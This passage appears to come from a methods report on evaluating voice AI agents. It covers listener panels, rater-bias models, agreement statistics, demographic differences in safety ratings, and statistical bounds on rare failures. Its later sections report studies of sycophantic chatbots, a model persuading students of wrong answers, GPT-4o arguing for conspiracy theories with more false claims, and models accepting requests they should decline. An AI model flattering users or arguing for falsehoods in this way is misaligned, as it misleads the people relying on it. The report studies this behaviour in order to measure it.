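Setting the task in advance also makes it easy to check accuracy. Suppose 30 participants phone a clinic's agent to ask for the earliest appointment on Tuesday, which the experimenter knows is at 9:20. Afterwards, 27 say the agent's information was accurate, but only 21 have written down 9:20. At least six people therefore accepted a time that was wrong or that they had misheard, and the recordings will show which. However, the check covers only the tasks the experimenter thought of, so participants told to book an appointment are unlikely to reveal whether the agent gives wrong answers about paracetamol.

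### New ITU work on AI

The ITU's Study Group 12, which sets quality standards, has several projects that may eventually fill some of these gaps. Since September 2020 it has been working on E.AIQ, *Framework for quality evaluation of conversational AI (C-AI) system* (2020). The project aims to define performance indicators for AI systems that deal with customers, which network managers could use to compare costs and benefits before installing one. Its target date is 2026.

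Two newer projects, both due in 2027, concern users' experience of the technology. P.MLS, or ITU-T's *Quality of speech generated with machine learning techniques* (2025), will provide tests in which people rate speech from modern AI models, including speech chatbots. P.AI-MOS, or ITU-T's *Objective quality assessment method for QoE in multimodal interaction with AI applications*, will produce software that predicts users' experience of AI systems that handle speech, images and video. Its editors plan to collect ratings from people, then build the software from those ratings. The faults they list include a long wait for the first word and sound that doesn't match the picture.

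Only P.PTQ's project description mentions truth. ITU-T's *Subjective evaluation of text quality in passive applications* (2026) will cover whether generated text is truthful and correct, as well as its grammar and tone. But it is meant for uses such as summaries and translations, and explicitly excludes chatbots. Even if the group meets its target of December 2027, evaluators of voice agents will have to adapt the method themselves.

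The June 2026 meeting that approved work on P.PTQ also put 15 recommendations forward for approval, but none of the three older AI projects was among them. According to the ITU summary, the meeting also agreed a technical report on users' emotional experience of language software.

### Callers, bystanders and simulated callers

Developers who can't wait for these standards have three ways to judge an agent in conversation. They can ask callers what they thought of it right after a call, play recorded calls to people who weren't on them, or have software act as the caller.

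Only the caller knows how much effort a call took. ITU-T cites studies of group calls in which active talkers were more sensitive to delay than people who mostly listened. But someone who only listens can give the agent's words their full attention, and a pharmacist can judge a recorded call without having to play the patient.

Bystanders should hear the call as it sounded at the caller's end. On a delayed line, Ann may hear a silence where Ben hears them both talking at once. ITU-T describes a measure of this mismatch. Software marks each pause, change of speaker and interruption at both ends, and the analyst calculates

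divergence = events that differ between the ends ÷ events that match.

If 45 events match and 15 differ, the divergence is 0.33. A recording made at the agent's end of such a call would leave out some of the interruptions that annoyed the caller.

Simulated callers are useful mainly because they can make so many calls. If an agent gives dangerous advice in one call out of 200, a test with 32 human callers has only a 15% chance of producing an example, while 1,000 simulated calls have a 99% chance. This assumes that simulated callers trigger the fault as often as real callers do.

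*Testing the Testers* (Andrés, Fedorov and colleagues, 2025) compared three commercial products that phone voice agents and grade the calls. All three tested the same customer-support agent for financial services. Ten people compared each pair of simulated calls and decided which caller sounded more natural and kept better to the scenario and the assigned personality. Evalion's product scored 61.0, Coval's 48.9 and Cekura's 43.0.

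The second part of the study compared the products' grading of 60 conversations with human verdicts. The questions included whether the agent repeated itself, closed the call properly and achieved the expected outcome. Evalion's product matched the human verdicts 86.7% of the time, Cekura's 75.7% and Coval's 62.7%. Three of the five authors work for Evalion, so these rankings need independent confirmation.

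Even if the rankings hold, they don't show that any of the products finds the faults that real callers would encounter. The judges decided whether a simulated caller sounded realistic, and a caller can sound realistic without mentioning that they have already taken the maximum dose. None of the six criteria for grading the agent covered truth or harm, and one of them was customer satisfaction, even though the customer was a computer program.

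Michael and Möller (2020) compared simulated conversations with human ones more directly in *Simulating Turn-Taking in Conversations with Delayed Transmission*. They recorded 174 conversations among 58 people with one-way delays of 0, 800 and 1,600 ms. They then had two programs hold 600 conversations with each other, using phrases cut from the recordings and timing based on the human conversations without delay.

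The programs imitated people reasonably well at 800 ms. In everyday scenarios, speakers changed less often in both the human and the simulated conversations. At 1,600 ms, the human speakers changed even less often, but the programs started changing turns more often again. The programs also talked over each other much more as delay grew, while the human pairs hardly did. Michael and Möller suggest that people change how they take turns when the delay is long. The programs still took turns as in calls without delay, so they would have been a poor guide to how people cope with a slow agent.

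ITU-T's standard *Simulating conversations for the prediction of speech quality* (2023) is meant to reproduce the timing and purpose of each utterance, while separate models predict the quality. Developers of voice agents could be similarly cautious, using simulated callers to find suspicious calls and having people judge them.

### When every rater has a different conversation

In a listening test, 24 people can rate the same recording. Callers in a live test each phrase the request differently and get different replies from the agent, so each conversation gets one rating, from its caller.

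Suppose 30 callers each speak to an agent once. Twenty-four rate the call 4 out of 5 and six rate it 2, for a mean of 3.6. The agent may have handled six calls badly, or the calls may have been about equally good and six callers were harder to please. The ratings alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Playing the recordings to bystanders helps explain the six callers' low ratings. If ten new listeners rate each call, and those six calls average about 2 while the rest average about 4, the agent probably did worse in the six. If each of the 30 calls averages about 3.6, the six callers may have been stricter, or something that doesn't bother bystanders, such as the wait before each answer, may have irritated them. The logged delays would help the evaluator decide between these two explanations.

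If every caller tries both agents, strict or generous callers don't give either agent an advantage, since each person applies the same standard to both. The conversations still differ, because by the second call the caller has practised the task and may already know the answer. Half the callers should therefore start with each agent.

Online arenas deal with the variation by collecting many votes. Andrés and colleagues describe Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous language models. It had gathered more than 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, and users agreed with experts 72% to 83% of the time. With enough votes, differences between users and between their questions largely average out, so the ranking of the models is more stable. But the ranking doesn't show how many people would object to a particular reply, because most people never see it. Speech adds another difficulty because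 a caller has to talk to the two agents one after the other, and the second conversation can go differently from the first.

An evaluator who needs many opinions on one reply can borrow from the Wizard of Oz test. Each caller talks freely to the agent. When the caller asks about the cold remedy, a hidden operator plays a prepared answer in the agent's voice, using the same recording for every caller. If the answer is a correct warning, the evaluator can see how many callers understand it and how many interrupt before it ends. All the callers judge the same words, although their earlier conversations differ and some may already be annoyed.

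## Listener reliability: separating error from disagreement

Callers who hear the same prepared answer will still rate it differently. Some of this variation is error, such as a lapse of attention or a habit of marking everything low. The rest is real disagreement, which would remain if everyone rated the answer again tomorrow. Telephone and television engineers have good methods for reducing error, but most of those methods treat disagreement as error too.

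### How many listeners are enough

In the invented codec test described earlier, 24 listeners gave a mean score of 3.42. The margin of error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of listeners, so panels of different sizes whose ratings varied as much would give these 95% confidence intervals:

| Listeners | Margin | Interval around 3.42 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | ±0.56 | 2.86 to 3.98 |
| 24 | ±0.43 | 2.99 to 3.85 |
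| 30 | ±0.38 | 3.04 to 3.80 |
| 100 | ±0.20 | 3.22 to 3.62 |

Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many listeners. ITU asks for at least 15 observers in BT.500, its television standard, and asks experimenters to label smaller studies "informal".

Speech researchers have often used few listeners. In *Are we using enough listeners?* (2015), Wester, Valentini-Botinhao and Henter found that more than 60% of the speech synthesis papers from a major conference in 2014 relied on fewer than 20.

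They then reanalysed the 2013 Blizzard Challenge, a competition in which 194 people had rated ten synthesizers and a human speaker. They drew 1,000 random panels of each size, counted how many of the 55 pairs of voices differed significantly, and compared each panel's ranking with the full one. They conclude that the number of significant differences stabilizes only with more than 30 listeners. With 30 paid listeners in soundproof booths, the rank correlation with the full results was above 0.98. Most of the remaining mismatch came from two pairs of systems that kept swapping ranks.

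Thirty listeners is a useful minimum for that kind of test, but comparing two very similar agents would require more. The type of listener matters too. Online volunteers found the fewest significant differences in naturalness for a given panel size, so Wester and colleagues recommend collecting much more data online. Speech experts found many differences, but on one of the two questions their ranking matched the overall result less closely than any other group's.

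### Why extra clips cannot replace listeners or voices

Wester and colleagues also recommend at least 150 ratings per system, which 30 listeners can provide by rating five clips each. Ten listeners could provide the same number by rating 15 each, but the result would be less precise. Extra clips average out a listener's momentary errors but not their opinion of the system, which will probably be similar from clip to clip.

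Suppose listeners' lasting opinions of a system have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and individual ratings scatter around those opinions with a standard deviation of 0.8. Then

standard error² = 0.6² ÷ listeners + 0.8² ÷ total ratings

| Listeners | Clips each | Total ratings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 150 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.19 |
| 30 | 5 | 150 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.10 |

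A hundred people who each rate one clip give a more precise result than ten people who each rate a hundred. Treating the ten listeners' 1,000 ratings as independent would give a standard error of 0.03, about a sixth of the true figure.

The same reasoning applies to voices. If one system's voices differ with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, testing a single voice raises the standard error for the 30-listener panel from 0.13 to 0.42. Testing eight voices brings it down to 0.19. This added error matters to a developer choosing a synthesis system, but not to one who has already chosen a voice and only wants to know how much people like it.

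Scores can also vary with the sentences used. In the Blizzard data, systems' scores changed substantially between groups of listeners who heard different sentences. Each group had only four or five paid listeners, though, so some of the change must have come from differences between the listeners.

### A model of rater bias and inconsistency

*The Accuracy of Subjects in a Quality Experiment* (Janowski and Pinson, 2015) analyses data from people who rated the same videos more than once on a five-point scale. Nobody repeated all their earlier scores exactly, and the random part of a person's ratings spanned about half the scale. Changing a "good" to a "fair" is therefore normal and doesn't mean the rater was careless.

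Janowski and Pinson (2014), in *Subject Bias*, had already proposed treating a rating as the item's true quality plus the rater's bias plus an error. Their 2015 model split the error in two, one part due to the rater and the other to the item, because some items are harder to score. Li, Bampis and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments*, dropped the item's part to make the calculation faster and more stable:

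rating = item's quality + rater's bias + rater's inconsistency × random noise

Here the noise has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The analyst estimates everything from the ratings themselves, in a loop:

1. Average the ratings of each item.
2. Estimate each rater's bias as their average distance from those means.
3. Subtract the item means and the biases. The spread of what remains is each rater's inconsistency.
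4. Recalculate each item's score from the bias-corrected ratings, weighting each rater by 1 ÷ inconsistency².
5. Update the biases and repeat from step 3 until the scores stop changing.

Suppose the loop has finished for a panel of three, and the analyst wants the score of one recording.

| Rater | Rating | Bias | Corrected rating | Inconsistency | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | +0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
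| Bo | 3 | −0.3 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Cy | 1 | −0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1 |

The weighted score is (4 × 3.5 + 4 × 3.3 + 1 × 1.2) ÷ 9 = 3.16. The plain mean is 2.67, and without Cy the corrected score would be 3.40. Cy's erratic ratings still count, but with only a ninth of the total weight.

Li and colleagues tested the model on 22 sets of video ratings, and it fitted every one better than plain averaging or ITU's older methods. One set included four people whose scores had been shuffled by a software fault. The main exclusion rule in BT.500 excluded only three of them, because too many of the fourth person's outlying scores fell on the same side of the mean. The model estimated high inconsistency for all four and therefore gave their scores little weight.

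ITU has since adopted the method in BT.500 as an option for difficult conditions, such as crowdsourcing or tests spread over several laboratories. ITU (2021) included a similar provision in P.913, a standard for testing video on modern screens. Pinson (2025) reports in *History of ITU-T Rec. P.910 and P.913* that the experts merged P.913 into an older standard once they trusted P.913's methods. The merged standard, ITU's *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (2023), lists the weighted score as a way to screen raters.

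### Bradley–Terry models for paired choices

When raters choose between two agents, there is no score to correct. The Bradley–Terry model instead gives each agent a strength and uses the difference between the strengths to predict the choice. Girard and colleagues used an extended version for their customer-service voices:

log-odds of choosing the first clip = order bias + strength of first − strength of second

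strength = system + voice + recording + this listener's own view of the system

The order bias also has a part specific to each listener. To turn log-odds x into a probability, the analyst calculates 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x).

Suppose the first clip's system has a strength of 0.5 and its voice adds 0.4, while the second clip's system has a strength of 0.2 and its voice subtracts 0.1. The clips' total strengths are 0.9 and 0.1. If listeners slightly favour whichever clip they hear second, by 0.2, the log-odds of choosing the first clip are 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.6, and a typical listener chooses it 65% of the time. For a listener whose dislike of the first system lowers its strength by 1.0, the log-odds are −0.4 and the chance falls to 40%.

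Girard and colleagues estimated a separate strength for each system but treated voices, recordings and listeners as random effects, meaning samples from larger populations. Unlike raw win rates, their estimates therefore have a margin of error that allows for listeners having heard only eight of each system's voices.

The last term, the listener's own view of the system, lets the analyst record that some people consistently prefer one system and others prefer its rival. Li and colleagues' model has no equivalent term, so this pattern would appear there partly as bias and partly as inconsistency.

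### What agreement statistics measure

Researchers often summarize a panel's reliability in one number. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items:

intraclass correlation = item variance ÷ (item variance + rater variance + noise variance)

The reliability coefficient is the item variance divided by the total variance. If the item variance is 1.5 and the other variances are 0.2 and 0.3, the coefficient is 0.75. If the same raters judge nearly identical items just as carefully, and the item variance is only 0.1, the coefficient falls to 0.17. The 0.13 that two listeners reached on vocal warmth in the mental-health study could therefore mean that they heard warmth differently, or that the agent sounded about equally warm in every conversation.

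The figure also depends on whether it describes one rater or a panel's average. Averaging 30 raters' scores divides the rater and noise variances by 30, which raises the 0.17 to 0.86. A paper that reports 0.86 should state which of the two the figure describes.

Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement expected by chance:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement

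Suppose two raters label 100 replies. They both call 90 safe and 2 unsafe, and they disagree about the other 8. Their agreement is 92%, mostly because nearly all the replies are safe. Of their 200 labels, 188 are "safe", so labels shuffled at random would disagree only 11.3% of the time, and alpha is 1 − 8 ÷ 11.3 = 0.29. The raters disagreed about 8 of the 10 replies that at least one of them called unsafe.

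A low alpha can't show why people disagree. Half the panel may be clicking at random, or two attentive groups may hold opposite views.

### When a reply has no single true score

Li and colleagues' model assumes that each item has one true quality and that each rater's score is distorted by their own bias and noise. This is a fair approximation for a crackle on the line, but it fails for the agent's joke about a caller's accent, which 17 raters scored 1 for harm and the three raters with that accent scored 5.

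The plain mean was 1.6 because 15% of the panel had the accent. If the share were 60%, as it might be among callers to a local clinic, the mean would be 3.4. Each mean reflects a particular mix of raters, so neither is the joke's true harm.

The weighted method makes this worse. The panel rated four replies and disagreed only about the joke, but the model cannot represent disagreement about a single item, so it treats it as inconsistency. After one round of the calculation, each of the three dissenting raters has about 1/32 of the weight of each of the other 17. The joke then scores only 0.02 points above the polite booking, compared with 0.6 in the plain means. The effect is extreme because the other 17 agree perfectly. Real raters are noisier, so the weights would differ less, but the dissenters would still get less weight.

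Confidence intervals can hide the problem too. Li and colleagues point out that if everyone rates every item, their standard formula gives all the items equally wide intervals, so the joke would look as settled as the polite booking. They offer an alternative based on how much each item's ratings vary, and the BT.500 formula also calculates the spread separately for each item.

BT.500 also suggests using the estimates to keep highly inconsistent people out of future tests. In a safety evaluation, that could exclude the three raters from every later panel for objecting to one joke.

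Current tests of voice AI also correct for raters' habits. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird et al., 2026) compared voice systems using more than 830,000 human ratings and a statistical model that removes rater bias. Three people rated each clip. That suits a comparison of whole systems, because errors average out over many clips, but it reveals little about any single clip. If 15% of people would object to a reply, there is a 61% chance (0.85³) that none of three randomly chosen raters would object.

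### Group differences in safety ratings

To study disagreement about safety, researchers need many ratings of the same conversation. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) collected them for text conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In the more balanced of its two collections, 123 Americans each judged the same 350 conversations for harm, bias, misinformation and other problems. The researchers removed 19 people for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving identical answers throughout. That left 104 judgments of every conversation, compared with three to five in most such projects.

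Aroyo and colleagues kept the whole distribution of votes for each conversation, along with the raters' gender, age group and ethnicity. Latine raters agreed with one another significantly more than other ethnic groups did on a standard measure of reliability. But White raters agreed most, and multiracial raters least, when agreement was measured by the share who chose the most popular answer. The results may differ because the popular-answer measure doesn't correct for chance, so a group that rates nearly every conversation safe scores well on it.

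*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) used the same collection to infer which rules each group seemed to apply. The groups differed over how a chatbot should handle misinformation and whether it should gently redirect the user, refuse outright or give practical advice when the stakes are high. But some rules that looked unique to a group were only another way of reaching the same labels. The paper does not claim that demographic identity causes the differences.

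*Whose View of Safety?* (2025) found a similar pattern in ratings of AI-generated images. It divided the agreement within each group by the group's agreement with everyone else, so a figure above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with outsiders. Generation Z raters as a whole scored only 1.03, but Black raters of that generation scored 1.38. An evaluator who had balanced the panel by age alone would have missed this difference.

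In *Just a strange pic* (2025), women gave higher average scores than men for harm both to themselves and to others. Scores also depended on whose harm the raters judged, with White raters averaging 0.70 for harm to themselves and 1.04 for harm to others. A safety question should therefore state whose harm it concerns.

*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) makes the broadest comparison. Its search found 1,062 candidate records, but only eight datasets reported both the raters' demographics and where the raters came from. All eight used text or images, so they can't show whether an agent's voice widens or narrows differences between groups of raters.

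Saakyan and colleagues first modelled each dataset with separate effects for items and raters, much as Li and colleagues did for bias. Adding age, gender and, where available, ethnicity improved the fit significantly in six of the eight datasets and reduced the variance between raters by an average of 5%. The result was almost the same when they instead added cultural zone, a grouping of countries by their answers to a worldwide values survey.

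If demographics explain five percent of the variance in raters' overall strictness, a standard deviation of 0.50 points would fall only to about 0.49 after accounting for them. Most differences in strictness are therefore within demographic groups, and filling quotas for age and gender will not capture them.

But groups can be equally strict overall and still object to different things. In this invented example, two groups rate the same two replies.

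| The agent's reply | Raters with the accent who call it harmful | Other raters who call it harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Mimics the caller's accent | 40% | 10% |
| Uses a blunt dialect expression | 10% | 40% |
| Average | 25% | 25% |

A model that includes only overall strictness would show no difference between these groups. To detect the difference, the analyst has to add a group-by-item effect, which lets a group's ratings depart from the others' on particular replies. Saakyan and colleagues' item-level analysis suggests that such cases are common. They estimate that about 10% of the items are culturally sensitive, meaning that a panel without enough cultural variety would probably pass them as safe. They also found that language models could not reliably replace raters from different cultures, but could help identify the items those raters would disagree on.

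An analyst who searches for group-by-item effects by testing 350 conversations separately at the 5% level should expect 17 or 18 false alarms even if the groups agree about everything. A new panel should confirm any difference that matters, and it needs enough people from each group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 20% in one group and 40% in the other on a single reply, the evaluator needs about 80 raters per group, well above the 30 that were enough to rank synthesizers.

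### Telling carelessness from lasting disagreement

Experimenters who play a reply twice to catch careless raters can also use the repeated ratings to measure how much of a panel's disagreement persists when raters hear the same reply again. BT.500 suggests repeating some items from one session to the next.

Suppose 40 people rate a reply twice. Their first ratings have a variance of 1.6, and the average squared difference between a person's two ratings is 0.8. Both ratings contain noise, so the noise variance is half of 0.8, or 0.4. The other 1.2, three-quarters of the total, is lasting disagreement between raters. If the same people's ratings of other replies show that overall strictness accounts for 0.3, the remaining 0.9 is disagreement about this reply in particular. Without the second ratings, the analyst could not have separated that 0.9 from the 0.4 of noise.

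For an individual rater, the analyst can look for these patterns:

| The rater's scores | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Change a lot when a reply is repeated | Carelessness or uncertainty |
| Stay the same, and are high for every reply | Strictness, or clicking the same answer throughout |
| Stay the same, and are high for a few replies | A personal view |
| Stay the same, and are high for the replies that others in the same group also mark high | A group-by-item effect |

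The polite booking is a useful control for the joke because a person who always clicks 5 would also rate the booking as very harmful.

Listeners who rate the same reply twice may remember their first rating and give it again, which makes them look more consistent than they are. The evaluator should put many other replies between the two or repeat the reply on another day. Changing the agent's voice would disguise the repeat but could also change the rating.

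Repeated ratings can also substitute for extra raters, but only when raters largely agree and most of the variation is noise. Janowski and Pinson conclude that one person who rates a video several times can to some extent replace several people. But if the three raters with the accent had been missing from the panel, more ratings of the joke from the other 17 would not have revealed the objection.

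### What to report instead of a mean

For faults in the sound, such as clicks or background noise, the weighted mean is a sensible summary. For judgments about content, the evaluator should publish the full distribution without weighting raters by consistency. A report on the joke might look like this:

| | Number of raters | Rated 1 | Rated 5 | Same score when repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters with the accent | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
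| Other raters | 17 | 17 | 0 | 17 |

Readers can see that the panel's answers differed by group and that none were mistakes. They can also calculate the average for their own mix of callers.

The counts in the table are too small for precise estimates. Three of the 20 people objected, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 36% for the share of similar people who would object. All three people with the accent objected, which gives an interval of about 44% to 100% for that group. The evaluator has good reason to take the objection seriously, but should recruit more people with that accent before saying how widely they share it.

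## What listener opinion cannot establish about safety

Individual ratings show who objected to a reply, but not whether the reply was true, how often the agent says something dangerous, or how a month of daily conversations affects people. Adding raters or screening them more strictly won't help, because raters don't have this information.

### When raters prefer the wrong answer

Raters rarely learn afterwards whether a reply was correct. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters with psychology students using text chat. The students answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. The model argued for the right answer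 in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

The table shows how many students adopted the model's answer in the fifth conversation.

| The model's record so far | Students who learned the right answer each time | Students who never learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

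Without feedback, models with perfect and very poor records were equally persuasive. Another experiment used questions that students had answered correctly with about 95% confidence. After talking to the model that was always wrong, 48% of students without feedback switched to the wrong answer, compared with 21% of those who received feedback.

The students resisted the model more when it was wrong. In the first conversation, about a question they felt sure of, the model won 84% of disagreements when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. The researchers had also told the model to be persuasive and picked questions that people often get wrong, so an ordinary agent would probably mislead fewer people. But a listening panel, like the students, usually works without feedback.

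Adding raters can make a panel's majority verdict less accurate if each rater is more likely to be wrong than right. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people agreed with 78% of an AI's wrong answers and 67% of its right ones when it gave no explanation or sources. The paper attributes this to its choice of questions, which fewer than half of people had answered correctly in a pilot. If each rater had a 40% chance of judging such a reply correctly, independently of the others, the majority of a 25-person panel would be right only 15% of the time, and the majority of a 101-person panel only 2% of the time.

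Raters can also reward an agent for agreeing with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people rated the quality of replies that affirmed whatever they thought about 9% higher than that of other replies. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked to three unlabelled chatbots, one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 55% chose the one that agreed. People who chose that chatbot were more likely to say that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

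Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared accuracy with approval by giving one language model different sets of instructions. A simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer to each test question. The model still gave the right final answer to 82% of questions when told to put accuracy first, 60% with no special instructions, and 9% when told to agree. Then 200 people each discussed policy questions with one version. They found the accuracy-first version the least respectful and least satisfying, and rated their trust in it 3.73 out of 5, compared with 4.26 for the version without special instructions.

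The accuracy scores and the ratings came from different tasks, so they don't show that anyone knowingly preferred a false answer. The accurate version may also have disagreed too bluntly. Neither of the two flattering versions scored significantly better than the ordinary one. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) likewise reports that ratings improved as replies went from critical to mildly affirming, then fell when the flattery became heavy. Raters may therefore notice blatant flattery but reward a subtler kind.

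Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, measured accuracy and approval in the same conversations. In one of their studies, 814 people discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for it or against it. A second AI system with web access judged 23% of GPT-4o's claims to be false when it argued for the theory, compared with 5% when it argued against. Yet people rated the arguments for the theory as 0.28 standard deviations stronger and no more biased. One likely reason is that people had picked theories they already found half plausible, so these arguments confirmed their suspicions.

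There is much less evidence about spoken replies. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), 24 people spoke with an AI persuader, and their views moved more than those of people in control conversations. However, participants could also read the transcript, and the experiment didn't test whether they favoured false replies. Developers have no reason to expect listeners to judge truth better than readers do, either from this experiment or from the earlier finding that an authoritative Mandarin voice steered people towards false information.

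### Who can settle a claim

An evaluator can often replace the panel's opinion with a record, a test or a specialist.

| What the evaluator wants to claim | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|
| The agent booked the time the caller asked for | The clinic's booking record |
| The agent keeps a correct answer when a caller objects | Questions with known answers, followed by pressure to change them |
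| The agent's advice about doses is safe | A pharmacist's written limits |
| The agent responds safely to a suicidal caller | Clinicians applying written criteria |
| Callers understand a warning and follow it | What callers do after the call |

The second row needs no listeners. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions, which software can mark, to test whether audio models give in to users.

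Assessing the fourth row requires clinicians as well as criteria. In the mental-health study described earlier, Kim and colleagues wrote a safety note for each script that set out what a safe reply must include, such as an acknowledgement of suicide risk and a crisis service in the user's region. The note also ruled out replies that accepted a role as a constant companion in place of human help. But an AI judge and two testers rated the replies, and Kim and colleagues say clinicians would have to assess them to establish clinical validity.

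Specialists can also be wrong or disagree, so two pharmacists should judge each doubtful reply separately, without knowing which agent gave it. The evaluator should report how often the pharmacists disagreed.

### What 300 safe conversations prove

Suppose callers rate 999 calls at an average of 4.5 out of 5. In one more call, the agent tells someone to exceed the maximum dose of paracetamol, and the caller rates the call 1. The mean falls to 4.4965, which a report would round to 4.5. If the caller believed the advice and rated the call 5, the mean would rise.

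Counting failures is more informative than averaging, but it takes a lot of conversations to rule out a rare one. If an agent fails in a share p of its conversations, the chance of seeing no failures in n of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a voice agent fails in 1% of conversations, the chance of 300 in a row without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So after 300 conversations without a failure, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. For n conversations without a failure, this upper limit is approximately 3 ÷ n.

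| Conversations, all without a failure | Failure rate that is still plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | Nearly 1 in 10 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Even the failure rate in the last row, 1 in 10,000, may be too high. At that rate, a service that takes a million calls a year would give dangerous advice 100 times a year. If the evaluator finds a single failure among the 30,000 conversations, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 1 in 6,300. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would then take about 47,000 conversations in total, with no second failure.

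The calculation assumes that the conversations are independent, that they resemble real calls, and that someone notices every failure. Three hundred ratings of the same recording count as one conversation.

### Why most flagged dialogues are safe

Somebody has to find the failures among all those conversations. In Ivry and Watanabe's test of synthetic dialogues, raters recognized about 97% of the unsafe dialogues and wrongly flagged about 15% of the safe ones. Suppose raters are equally accurate on 10,000 real dialogues, of which 1% are unsafe.

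| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 97 | 3 | 100 |
| Safe | 1,485 | 8,415 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,582 | 8,418 | 10,000 |

Only 97 of the 1,582 flagged dialogues, about 6%, are unsafe. An evaluator who used the share of dialogues that were flagged as the agent's failure rate would report 16%, but the true rate is 1%.

In theory, the evaluator can correct for this:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

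With the figures above, this is (15.8 − 15) ÷ (97 − 15), or 1%. If the evaluator assumed a false-alarm rate of 14%, the result would be 2.2%, and at 16% it would be negative. Ivry and Watanabe's five raters had false-alarm rates with a standard deviation of 7.7 percentage points, so nobody could know the panel's rate precisely enough. The panel's rate might also drift as unsafe dialogues become rare, as judgments of threats and unethical proposals did in the experiments described earlier.

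### Two-stage review and targeted sampling

A second review can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose clinicians check the 1,582 flagged dialogues, recognize 95% of the unsafe ones and wrongly confirm 1% of the safe ones. They will confirm about 92 unsafe dialogues and 15 safe ones, so 86% of the confirmed cases are unsafe. They also check 1,582 dialogues instead of 10,000.

Clinicians can only review the dialogues that untrained raters send them, though. The 97% detection rate is for harms such as threats and harassment, and the raters might recognize a much smaller share of wrong doses. If they caught only 30 of the 100 unsafe dialogues, the clinicians would never see the other 70.

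The clinicians should therefore also check a random sample of the dialogues that nobody flagged. If the first stage missed 70, a sample of 500 has a 98% chance of including at least one of them, compared with about 16% if it missed only three. Finding several would strongly suggest that the first stage isn't working.

Evaluators can also look where failures are most likely. Suppose an agent has taken 100,000 calls and 50 were dangerous, including 40 of the 4,000 calls that mentioned medicines. Experts can review only 2,000 calls. If they choose the calls at random, they can expect to find one dangerous call. If they review 1,500 of the medicine calls and 500 of the others, they can expect to find about 15.

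They then have to scale up each group separately. Finding 15 dangerous calls in a sample of 1,500 medicine calls suggests about 40 among all 4,000. But finding none in a sample of 500 from the other 96,000 calls would still be consistent with a rate as high as 0.6%, or about 570 dangerous calls. Targeted sampling is a good way to find failures, but it provides little evidence about the calls it leaves out.

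Test scripts can be targeted in the same way. Kim and colleagues wrote extra scripts about self-harm and depression, and every script ended with a request the model should decline. The 58% acceptance rate in speech therefore isn't an estimate of how often real callers will hear the model accept a request it should decline.

### Harms that appear after weeks of use

A caller who rates an agent straight after one call can't report how a month of calls will affect them. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of longer-term effects in which researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics.

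Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use (compulsive use that harms other parts of life). The table gives regression coefficients for three of these. Comparisons between voice and text adjust for how long people used the chatbot each day, and a negative figure means a better outcome.

| Outcome after four weeks | Neutral voice, compared with text | Engaging voice, compared with text | More daily use |
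|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Emotional dependence | −0.07 | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.04 |

Both voices did slightly better than text, but the advantage faded among people who used the chatbot longer each day. Among heavy users, the neutral voice was associated with less contact with other people and more problematic use than text was.

The link with heavy use doesn't prove that the chatbot made people lonelier. Fang and colleagues didn't assign how much people used it, and lonely people may have talked to it more. Adjusting for time also complicates the comparison of voices, because people spent an average of 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 4.4 with text. If a voice harms people by keeping them talking, the adjustment removes that harm.

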